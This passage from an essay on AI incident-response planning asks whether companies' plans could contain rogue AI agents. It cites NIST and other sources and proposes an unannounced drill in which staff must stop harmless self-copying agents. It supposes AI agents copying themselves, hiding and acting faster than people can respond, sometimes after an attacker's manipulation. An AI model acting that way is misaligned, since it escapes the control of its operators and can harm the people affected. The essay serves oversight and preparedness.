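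| Can it work before anyone knows the cause? | The response depends on a correct diagnosis | Doubtful: the definition excludes agents that an attacker has manipulated |
| Can outsiders check it and stop the activity? | The organisation approves its own plan | Fail: they recommend outside auditors, but a company's leaders decide when to resume |
| Has anyone carried out the hardest step? | Only discussion and paperwork | Depends on the company: they recommend drills, and each company would have to show its results |

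The second result is better than it looks because NIST has admitted the problem, which the Alaskan oil planners had not done. In a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST warned that response methods for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants also feared that failing AI agents could act faster than people could respond.

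The third weakness would matter most in the first hours. A company that finds an agent copying itself may not know whether an attacker told it to, so the company should stop the agent before classifying the incident.

The fourth is the most serious. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies tend to abandon voluntary restraint under commercial pressure to keep up with rivals, unless there are outside checks and enforcement. Making a practice compulsory can also take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but the final rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

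The practices are also written for companies, so a hospital or a household could not use them to decide what to do. The results amount to a sensible checklist, but a company could adopt all ten practices and still have a fantasy document, meaning a plan that mainly reassures.

An unannounced drill would help show whether a company's plan reduces harm or mainly reassures. At 3 a.m. an outside auditor would release 1,000 harmless agents, programmed to copy themselves and hide, into a closed replica of the company's network. Night staff would have to stop every one. Suppose the company promised in its plan to do this in ten minutes, but staff take three hours and miss 40 agents. A regulator could then limit how many agents the company runs at once until it passes the drill, so that a failure of preparedness leads directly to more prevention.
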